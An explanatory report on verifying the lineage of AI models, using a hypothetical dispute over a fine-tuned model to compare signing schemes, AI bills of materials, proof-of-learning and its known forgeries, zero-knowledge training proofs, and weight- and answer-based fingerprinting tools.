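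Records can also disappear on the way to the bank. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the model-signing project, ralphbean argues that the signature on a model should not cover the other attestations that accompany it. Security teams and auditors add attestations as they scan and test the model over its life, and each addition would break the original signature if that signature covered the attestations too. But this means somebody can delete the attestation that names Basalt, and Wren's signature will still pass. ralphbean accepts this, and expects customers who care about attestations to reject any model that arrives without the ones they require.

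A companion proposal, ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from its producer through a public repository to a company's internal catalogue, with a new signature added at each stop. It allows the company to keep all, some or none of the earlier attestations, so the catalogue can lose the model's lineage without anyone lying or making a mistake. An employee who looks only at the catalogue might find a valid signature from the company's own security team and no mention of Basalt.

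### Protected hardware

Finch's cluster produces its own records, so an intruder who controls the cluster can falsify them. *Atlas*, by Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), describes a system that tries to reduce this risk with hardware. Each step of a model's production runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a computer that even its operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware itself measures which software is running there.

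Atlas hashes every file that enters or leaves a step. When the step ends, Atlas signs a record with a key generated inside the protected environment. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so the record for Finch's merge would contain the hashes of two fine-tuning records, and each of those would contain the hash of Basalt's record. A public log, adapted from Rekor, stores the records and the expected hashes of the files and software. A verifier can trace the chain back as far as needed.

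Atlas is designed to withstand dishonest cloud companies, repositories and developers, but it depends on the hardware, the log's operator and the verifiers being trustworthy. It isn't designed to stop physical attacks or side-channel leaks, such as those through timing or power use. In preliminary tests, which involved fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model for ranking search results, it added less than 8% overhead to training. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge gaps in attestation for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, so these tests are weak evidence of the overhead for a frontier model.

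Even with perfect hardware, Atlas would record Lectern's 200,000 answers only as a dataset with a hash. Unless Lectern had also run its model under Atlas, nothing in the chain would show that a model wrote the answers, or which model, so the chain would omit one of Wren's contributors.

### Bills of materials

The AI bill of materials grew out of the software bill of materials, which a US government agency formalised in 2018 so that companies could find which of their programs contained a vulnerable component. The two main formats are SPDX, an international standard, and CycloneDX. Both now have extensions for AI.

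Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX records what role a dataset played or which code and data produced which weights. They say SPDX treats a dataset as a generic file or package with a name, licence and checksum, while CycloneDX treats it as a component of type "data". If they are right, a bill of materials for Wren could list Basalt's model and Lectern's answers without showing that the model supplied the starting weights and the answers supplied the training text.

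They also object that neither format cryptographically links a component to the claims about it. Their alternative, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), has separate signed entries for datasets, training code, configuration and weights, and each entry points back to its sources. TAIBOM treats weights as data, so a base model like Basalt's would presumably be recorded that way.

TAIBOM's designers based this comparison on the formats' features rather than on a trial, so it deserves some caution. A publisher can also sign an SPDX document by wrapping it in an in-toto attestation, which ralphbean lists as one of the normal ways to use the signing tools. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because their scheme assumes that dataset providers and signing authorities are honest. They leave for future work how to withdraw a signed entry when, for example, a dataset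 turns out to be poisoned.

The publisher or its software usually fills in the fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX to automate much of this. Its programs list the installed software, track which models a job loads, and record each model's hash, architecture and number of parameters. The paper tests them on a cancer-prediction workflow built on decision trees, a far simpler case than a language model with several parents.

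Software like this could record that Finch's training job loaded a file whose hash matches Basalt's weights. It couldn't determine where Basalt's training data came from or that Lectern's model wrote the answers. A person has to enter those facts, and often nobody does. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that found provenance information on Hugging Face widely incomplete.

Automation can also create disagreements. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that tools that generate ordinary software bills often produce different lists from the same input, because they read files and resolve dependencies differently. If the bank's consultant uses a different tool from Finch's, the two bills for Wren may conflict even if everyone is honest and uses the same definitions.

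Finch might be willing to fill in most fields but not to reveal its training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer in this position publish a short cryptographic commitment to the data, which could go in the bill of materials. Finch could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the committed set without revealing the other documents, which would help in a copyright dispute. But the proof applies only to the committed set. To show that it trained on that set and nothing else, Finch would need separate evidence about the training run.

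### Who signs now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do this. Google has tried the format on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first says the format is integrated into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, authors upload a model as usual and the site signs it automatically in their name.

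Hugging Face matters more because many publishers release their models there. It has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. When ralphbean wrote the proposal on naming attestations, Hugging Face had no feature for signing the models it received, though the signing project planned to approach the company about one.

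Automatic signing would probably raise these numbers a lot, since most publishers won't do extra work that mainly benefits their customers. However, it makes the signature only as reliable as the publisher's account. If a thief uploads a model with one of those leaked access tokens, a site that signs automatically will sign it in the victim's name.

A more ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), would extend the chain to the answers a model gives. It specifies five linked records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantised version, the deployment on a server and each answer. Harbour would sign every answer and attach a hash of the weights that supposedly produced it. Its customers could check the signature and hash, and if Harbour switched to another model, it would at least have to change the hash or sign a false one. The deployment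 record can include evidence from protected hardware, which would make a false hash harder to pass off as genuine.

Sharif submitted this as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard. This version is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026. Its sample record for training data has a field declaring that all of the data is licensed, and signing the record can make that unproven claim seem more credible.

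### Merged parents and random training

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the lineage of AI models because both frameworks assume that each product has a single parent and that anyone can repeat the build and get the same result. Neither assumption holds for Wren, since it is a merge, has a teacher, and was trained with some randomness.

The first half of this criticism seems overstated. SLSA's input field is a list, so Finch can enter both fine-tuned copies as inputs to the merge. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes linked attestations as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of files, and Atlas likewise stores a hash for every input. But the input list lacks a standard way to distinguish a base model from a teacher or an ordinary dataset. Finch could describe each input's role in its own words elsewhere in the record, but another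 company's software might not be able to interpret the description.

The criticism applies much more to Sharif's draft. Each record in that draft points to one previous record, and the sample record for weights has a field for the training data but none for a base model. Finch could fill in every field of that record without mentioning Basalt.

The second half of the criticism is more serious because the bank cannot expose tampering by retraining the model and comparing hashes. Retraining gives different weights even when everyone is honest, so the bank has to rely on whoever signed the record. But a signer's system can be compromised. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. Early in 2026, attackers compromised its automated build system and published a version that stole passwords and keys. The signatures were valid because the legitimate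 system had produced them.

They suggest separating repeatable steps from the rest. Quantisation, for example, can give the same output every time. If Harbour published its version of Wren along with the tool and settings it used, the bank could quantise Finch's release and compare hashes, without trusting Harbour. The bank would then have to trust Finch only about the training steps. That would be an improvement, but disputes about lineage are usually about those steps.

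### Two valid chains for one file

Suppose the bank finds that a fifth company, Corvid, offers a model called Rook, and that the weights file of Rook has exactly the same hash as that of Wren. Call this hash 7c1e. Finch has signed a chain in which 7c1e comes from Basalt's weights, with hash b402. Corvid has signed one in which 7c1e comes from Corvid's own base model, with hash e95a. The bank runs every check it can:

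| Check | Finch's chain | Corvid's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weights file match the signed hash? | Yes, 7c1e | Yes, 7c1e |
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the certificate name the expected company? | Yes, Finch | Yes, Corvid |
| Does the public log contain the entry? | Yes | Yes |
| Has somebody signed the named parent? | Yes, Basalt signed b402 | Yes, Corvid signed e95a |
| Can the bank repeat the training and get 7c1e? | No | No |

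For an ordinary program with a repeatable build, the check in the last row would settle the dispute. The bank could start from each parent, follow the recorded steps and see which one produced the file. It cannot do that here, and the remaining checks only confirm who signed what. Basalt's signature does not help Finch much, because Basalt signed its own weights and anyone can name a published file as a parent without asking. Researchers have produced similar conflicts between valid credentials for images.

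The bank can still conclude that at least one company got the file from the other, or that both got it from somebody else. Training is random, so two companies working separately would practically never end up with the same billions of weights. Both chains could be correct but incomplete if the file is a merge of a descendant of b402 and a descendant of e95a, so the bank should ask each company whether its list of parents is meant to be exhaustive.

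If both say yes, the obvious next step is to compare the dates in the log. For example, if Finch logged 7c1e in March and Corvid logged it in June, Finch had the file by March. But Corvid might have trained it in January, kept it private and had it stolen. The earlier entry makes Finch's account more plausible but doesn't prove it.

A better test is to compare the models' weights. Finch's fine-tuning was brief, so if its account is true, 7c1e should still be very close to b402. If 7c1e is close to b402 and no closer to e95a than an unrelated model would be, Corvid's chain is almost certainly false. But Corvid may have anticipated this test by training Wren a little further and signing the result as e95a, which would make the supposed parent a child of Wren. Then 7c1e would be close to both b402 and e95a.

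The age of e95a would decide the dispute. If an independent party held a copy of e95a, or its hash was in the public log, before Finch had trained Wren, Corvid cannot have made e95a from Wren. If the earliest trace of e95a is from June, and Basalt's weights were public long before March, the bank should believe Finch.

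## Training logs and proofs that a training run took place

The bank could also ask Finch and Corvid to show how they trained the file. Whoever trained it should have *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training), a list of the training data in the order it was used, the random seeds that set this order, and a loss curve, which plots the model's error over the course of training. These records have to be consistent with each other, which makes them harder to fake than a line on a model card. If Finch's log lists 50 million particular tokens as the training data between two checkpoints, an examiner can train the first checkpoint on those tokens and compare the result with the second. The examiner can also measure each checkpoint's error and compare it with the loss curve.

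If Corvid made its supposed parent, e95a, by training Wren further, it has a genuine history, but that history runs from 7c1e to e95a. To back up its signed chain, Corvid needs a history from e95a to 7c1e, and another showing where e95a came from.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a formal way to check such histories. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the *gradient*, which measures how the average error on the batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error:

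*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *ηg*ₜ + *z*ₜ

Here *W*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *g*ₜ for the gradient, *η* for the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move) and *z*ₜ for a tiny random error from the hardware. For Finch, a proof-of-learning would go like this:

1. During training, Finch saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
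2. Finch encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. Nobody else can then copy the proof and claim to have published it first.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If Finch says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
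5. The verifier accepts the proof if every repeated stretch ends within a set distance, *δ*, of the checkpoint that Finch saved.

The verifier focuses on large changes between checkpoints because genuine training mostly produces small ones, while a forger who strings together unrelated checkpoints usually leaves at least one large jump.

For lineage, the check on the starting weights matters most. Without it, Corvid could train Wren a little further and claim that Wren's weights were a random starting point. When Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, the statistical test could distinguish its weights from random ones after about seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing. Finch started from Basalt's weights, so a complete proof for Wren would also need a proof from Basalt. If Basalt has none, Finch can prove only what it did to b402.

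### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Honest repetitions of a training run don't match exactly because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and that different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

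Jia and colleagues measured how large these differences become, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. Repeating a single step of the image classifier's training gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same data order and starting weights, gave about 0.96, so the result was nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches, with a *δ* above the hardware noise but well below 1.

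Short stretches require more checkpoints, but the storage is manageable for a fine-tune. At two bytes per weight, Wren's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. If Finch trained on 500,000 tokens per step, its 600 million tokens took 1,200 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 12 checkpoints, or 168 gigabytes, for each of the two fine-tuned copies. The bank can check Finch's merge without a tolerance if it can repeat the averaging exactly.

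### Counterfeit histories

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce proofs that passed the check with significantly less computation.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven inventors of the original scheme, then examined both claims in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the earlier counterfeits either could not be reproduced or worked only under lax settings, which a verifier could tighten. But they also devised new counterfeits that worked across settings and required a fraction of the computation.

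Fang and colleagues traced the problem partly to the tolerance, *δ*. Nobody has a precise model of hardware noise, so a verifier cannot set *δ* tightly enough to exclude every forgery without also rejecting honest logs. A predictable rule for choosing which steps to check also helps a forger. More fundamentally, nobody has proved that constructing a valid history from the final weights takes as much work as the original training. The researchers concluded that a provably robust check would require a better understanding of how training works.

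Passing under the 2021 rules is therefore only weak evidence that a log is honest, because a skilled forger may also pass. A clear failure is more informative, since an honest log should pass if the verifier has chosen *δ* well. If Corvid's history fails and Finch's passes, the bank has good reason to prefer Finch's account.

Researchers have since tried to repair the scheme. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, report a version that resists the attacks that broke earlier ones. *SciCheck* (2026) prevents the developer from predicting which training steps will be checked. The developer first publishes a hash that covers its checkpoints, and the verifier then picks stretches of training at random, using a number generated after the hash was published.

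Random checks are likely to catch widespread fakery but can easily miss a single false stretch of the training history. If 5% of the stretches are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. If only one stretch in 1,000 is false, 60 checks would find it only 6% of the time. One stretch is enough to bring in another company's weights, so a verifier interested in lineage should check unusually large jumps in the weights as well as a random sample.

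### Different data, same weights

A training log can contain genuine checkpoints and still misstate the training data, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They asked whether a log could prove that a company had removed a person's data from a model when required to, for example by privacy law.

A model with one weight illustrates the difficulty. The model predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by its weight *w*, and its error on an example is ½(*wx* − *y*)², which gives a gradient of (*wx* − *y*)*x*. The weight starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Here are two batches with no example in common:

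| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| First example | *x* = 1, *y* = 3 | *x* = 1, *y* = 5 |
| Its gradient | (1 − 3) × 1 = −2 | (1 − 5) × 1 = −4 |
| Second example | *x* = 2, *y* = 4 | *x* = 2, *y* = 3 |
| Its gradient | (2 − 4) × 2 = −4 | (2 − 3) × 2 = −2 |
| Average gradient | −3 | −3 |
| New weight | 1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3 | 1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3 |

An examiner who sees the weight go from 1 to 1.3 cannot tell which batch the developer used. More steps don't help here, because both batches have the same average gradient, (5*w* − 11)/2, at every weight. A developer that trained on batch A could submit a log that lists batch B, and every checkpoint would still be correct.

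Thudi and colleagues call two datasets *forgeable* if each can stand in for the other in this way, up to a small error at each step. They proved that such datasets exist for the standard method of training on batches. Substitutes are easier to find when batches are larger, because averages over many examples from the same source tend to be similar. In a test on a small network that reads handwritten digits, they replaced batches containing a chosen example with batches that lacked it. With batches of 1,000 examples, the resulting weights differed by only about 10⁻⁶, before accounting for hardware noise. They concluded that neither the final weights nor the log can prove that a developer left out a particular piece of data.

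But a real model has billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to match the gradient for all of them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries do not match closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculated that data that could serve as a substitute for a single step is rare. It leaves open whether a forger could deviate at one step and make up for it later. Forging therefore seems to limit what a log can prove, but it does not yet seem to be an easy way to cheat.

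Forged data would not hide Basalt's contribution to Wren, because the checkpoints would still start at b402. It could in principle hide Lectern's contribution. But Finch could do that much more easily by submitting the real file of answers and saying that its own staff wrote them, since the training would still repeat perfectly.

### Testing the claimed data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for whether a developer trained on the data it claims. They address forging by not letting the developer choose the order of the data. The developer hashes every example, hashes the results together with a short random number, and uses the output as the random seed. The seed determines the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. If Finch later replaced a single answer in its file, the seed would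 change and produce a completely different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.

To see whether the order fits, the verifier uses the fact that models temporarily memorise what they have just read. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the measure is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on held-out examples − error on *d*

This is usually highest at the checkpoint right after the model read *d*, and then fades. If Finch invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the peak will be missing or weak. The verifier needs to run the model on only about 1% of the data, which takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and found the same pattern in models with up to 1 billion.

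The memorisation test cannot reveal data that Finch left off its list, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. The verifier can detect large additions by repeating the affected stretch of training, but can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect hidden backdoors or small copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the developer doesn't know the data in advance.

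### Exact replay and signed steps

The verifier would need no tolerance if there were no hardware noise. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed this noise from the training of Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software fixes the order of every sum and the method of rounding, so an ordinary laptop or a different brand of graphics processor gets the same result as the original cluster. The run took 80,957 steps and used about 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay a step and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

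An exact bit-for-bit match is much stronger evidence than an approximate one, since even a small undeclared addition should change some bits. But replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, so the guarantee depends on many volunteers to replay every step between them. Training also cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software.

Other work might make it easier to replay a training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) replicated training runs across three types of NVIDIA processor. *Hawkeye* (2026) lets the developer keep its usual software. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor, provided the verifier knows which chip the developer used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but an exact replay has to reproduce every other operation too.

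*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that accepts some noise and records every training step as it happens. A program that runs alongside the training hashes each batch and a compressed sketch of the weights, signs the result and links it to the previous record. It also replays a random 1% of the steps. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When they split the 2-billion-weight model across two graphics processors, the kind of setup in which the system performs best, training was at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

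The weak point is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. If Corvid could alter or imitate it, Corvid could presumably sign any history it liked.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Finch could publish cryptographic commitments to its data and weights, then prove that training on that data produced those weights. Verifiers could check the proof without repeating the training or allowing the noise tolerance that helps forgers.

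The problem is the time it takes to make the proof. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves each training step and combines the results into one short proof (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). It takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take 188 days. Another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per step for a network of 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

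Fine-tuning is more promising, because a developer can freeze the base model and train only an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second. The method suits questions of lineage because the proof starts from public base weights. But if each step covered 2,048 tokens and still took 16.8 seconds to prove for a model like Wren, proving the training on Finch's 600 million tokens would take about 57 days for each copy.

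Liang and colleagues report much faster times for language models, 41 to 59 seconds at 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations. They do not grow with the length of training because the method proves how well a finished model scores on the auditor's test, not how the developer trained it. Corvid could therefore pass such a test with a stolen copy of Wren, even though the paper's title includes the words "proof of training".

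Protected hardware, which Atlas relies on, is another way to keep the data secret, and it now includes graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts data in memory and on the links between chips. The hardware signs a report on the software it is running, and a remote party can trace that report back to the manufacturer. Large models train on many machines at once, but Spoczynski and colleagues left training across several protected machines to future work on Atlas.

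For older graphics processors without this protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the unprotected processor does the heavy computation and a small protected one repeats a random sample of it.

### What the developer has to reveal

How much Finch would have to disclose varies a great deal:

| Method | What Finch reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings and the data for the steps under test | A verifier that will keep them secret |
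| Choi and colleagues' data tests | All training data, code and checkpoints | A trusted verifier, possibly on a sealed-off cluster |
| Training Witnesses | A signed record, and the state of the model when training began | The record to anyone, the starting state to the verifier |
| Exact replay, as with Open-1B | Data, code and regular checkpoints | Everyone |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments to the private data and weights, and the proof | Anyone |
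| Protected hardware | Hashes of the software and files, and the hardware's signed report | Anyone who trusts the chipmaker |

Finch may not want even a trusted verifier to see its data. If Lectern's terms forbid customers to train on its answers, the file of 200,000 answers is evidence of a breach. A refusal to open the logs could therefore mean either that Finch did not train Wren or that it trained Wren on data it shouldn't have used.

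Another obstacle is that none of these methods can be added to a finished run. Finch has to choose a data-based seed before training, and a signing program or protected hardware has to be in place when training starts. For most existing models, the best evidence is whatever ordinary logs and checkpoints the developer kept, such as the training logs that Upstage disclosed in a dispute over one of its models. If Finch deleted its checkpoints to save 168 gigabytes, it has no history to show the bank.

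## Tests that recognise a model's ancestry from its weights or answers

Even if Finch has deleted its checkpoints, the bank can examine Wren. The weights Finch released are mostly Basalt's with small changes, and some quirks of Basalt's model remain in Wren's answers.

Models trained separately from scratch end up with unrelated weights, because each starts from different random values. Fine-tuning usually changes the inherited weights only a little, because it is brief. Finch was fine-tuned on 600 million tokens, which is 0.006% of the 10 trillion used to train Basalt.

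To measure how much of the original is left, an examiner can write each model's weights as a long list and compute the *cosine similarity* of the two lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of list *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a heavily quantised copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, scored 0.9998 against its parent. A change at right angles to the original list, about 2% of its length, would produce this score, since 1/√(1 + 0.02²) ≈ 0.9998.

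### Five signals and a threshold

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit combines several comparisons of this sort. In stage 1, it compares the two models' configuration files, which give the number of layers, their widths and other features of the design. If the specifications are identical, the kit can classify the models as related without loading any weights. If the files leave the matter open, it goes on to stage 2 and extracts five signals from the weights:

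| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of the embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small layers that rescale values between larger ones, and which fine-tuning barely changes |
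| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The kit combines the signals into one score between 0 and 1 and uses 0.70 as the threshold. It also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score. Two models can share a tokenizer without one descending from the other, as StableLM and Pythia do.

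Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. Its four errors included the drastic distillation described earlier and a model whose developer had rebuilt the whole vocabulary for a specialist field. All four seem to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it found 51 of the 55 and made no false matches.

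Stage 1 calls for more caution than this result suggests. Cisco acknowledges that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights, and its Constitution does not count shared architecture as evidence of a link. The kit correctly separated Open LLaMA from Llama 2, so it doesn't treat every shared design as a match. But if the kit reported that Wren was related to Basalt's model, the bank should check that the result came from stage 2.

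### Spectral fingerprints

Most of Cisco's signals work best on models of the same shape. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, designed a fingerprint that can also compare models of different sizes. A layer's weights form matrices, and each matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's *singular values*, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The fingerprint condenses them into a single number:

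*t*(*W*) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A test called Trace compares two models using the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a matrix, which is quick to compute. Computing this number for each layer gives a curve from the first layer to the last. Trace stretches the curve of the model with fewer layers to match the length of the other, computes the correlation between the two curves, and averages the result over seven kinds of matrix.

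| Relationship | Pairs | Trace scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers, no shared weights | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Same base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | close to 1 |

Trace clearly separates models that share a base from the rest, but two older weight-based methods in the same comparison also separated them perfectly from same-series models. Trace's advantage is in recognising models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This may help identify a developer's habits, but belonging to the same series would not count as lineage under Cisco's Constitution.

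Even this advantage looks fragile. Chen and colleagues report more than 110 pairs, but about half are copies of the others with a little random noise added to the weights. The noise hardly changed the scores for pairs with the same base, but it sharply lowered the scores for three of the ten same-series pairs. The score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B dropped from 0.62 to 0.03, which is lower than the scores for nearly all the unrelated pairs.

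A companion measure, *subspace alignment*, estimates how much a model has changed from its base. It takes the 256 directions that each weight matrix stretches most and measures how far they have rotated, concentrating on the worst-aligned ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. Meta's own instruction-following version scored 0.814. Trace gave all three models scores of almost 1.

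Chen and colleagues used both measures to compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. Trace gave 0.999, but subspace alignment gave only 0.401. These scores revealed the base model and a lot of later change, but not that the training text came from DeepSeek R1. Similarly, a weight test on Wren could find Basalt but would miss Lectern.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

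The modelDNA tool compares models by sampling their weights instead of downloading them whole. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model, which is about 15 gigabytes in full, and always samples the same positions so that it can compare models weight by weight. It combines four kinds of evidence: the spread of weight values in each layer, the small rescaling layers, the cosine similarity of the samples, and the singular values.

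When models have different shapes, some signals are unavailable. Cisco's kit leaves out the missing signals and relies more on the others, while modelDNA replaces each one with the average for unrelated models. This pulls modelDNA's score towards "unrelated" and makes a false match less likely. The tool names a parent only if it calculates a probability of at least 90%, and labels results between 50% and 90% unresolved.

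Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. None of 107 unrelated pairs crossed the 90% line, and the highest score among them was 66%. They excluded two harder cases from this count. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" for it, with a note that the layer counts differed. A reader who overlooked the note could mistake this result for evidence that the model was independent.

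Unlike the spectral measures, modelDNA can also calculate the proportions of a merge. Suppose two of the weights in Basalt's model are 1.00 and 2.00. In Finch's accuracy copy they are 1.10 and 2.00, in its tone copy 1.00 and 2.20, and in Wren 1.05 and 2.10. Subtracting Basalt's values leaves changes of (0.10, 0) for accuracy, (0, 0.20) for tone and (0.05, 0.10) for Wren. Wren's change equals half the accuracy change plus half the tone change, so Finch mixed the two copies equally.

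The tool finds the proportions that best fit half a million sampled weights. It requires them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as subtracting the base. Without this step, the parents are so alike that the calculation gives little more than noise. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published a mix of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the case ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

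The method needs a list of possible parents, and a wrong list gives misleading proportions. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, the tool gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44, although it did not classify the result as a merge. Finch never released its two copies, so nobody outside the company could recover Wren's recipe this way.

Chen and colleagues tested only one merged model, made from two descendants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Trace gave it a perfect score against the shared base and against both parents. These scores are enough to identify the base, but not to show how much each parent contributed.

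### Comparing answers

Harbour's customers have no weights to examine, so they have to rely on answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the next token each model predicts after a short random prompt. Any two competent models will often continue a sentence in the same way, so the test also measures how often the suspect model agrees with *control models*, which are similar in purpose but known not to be its ancestors.

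Suppose Wren agrees with Basalt's model on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption being tested, is that Wren agrees with Basalt's model no more often than with the control. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is around 10⁻¹⁰, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test repeats this comparison with every control, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and reports a link only if Wren agrees with Basalt's model significantly more often than with any control.

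Similar training data could still explain a result with a tiny p-value. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

This problem can make a larger test less reliable. If Wren agreed with Basalt's model on 50% of prompts and with a control on 48%, the p-value would be about 0.19 with 1,000 prompts but 0.002 with 10,000. The larger test would report a link, even though shared data could easily explain the two-point gap. Nikolić and colleagues observed this effect on a benchmark of small models. With 2,000 prompts instead of 500, the test found 77% of real descendants, up from 56%, but 92% of the links it reported were correct, down from 95%.

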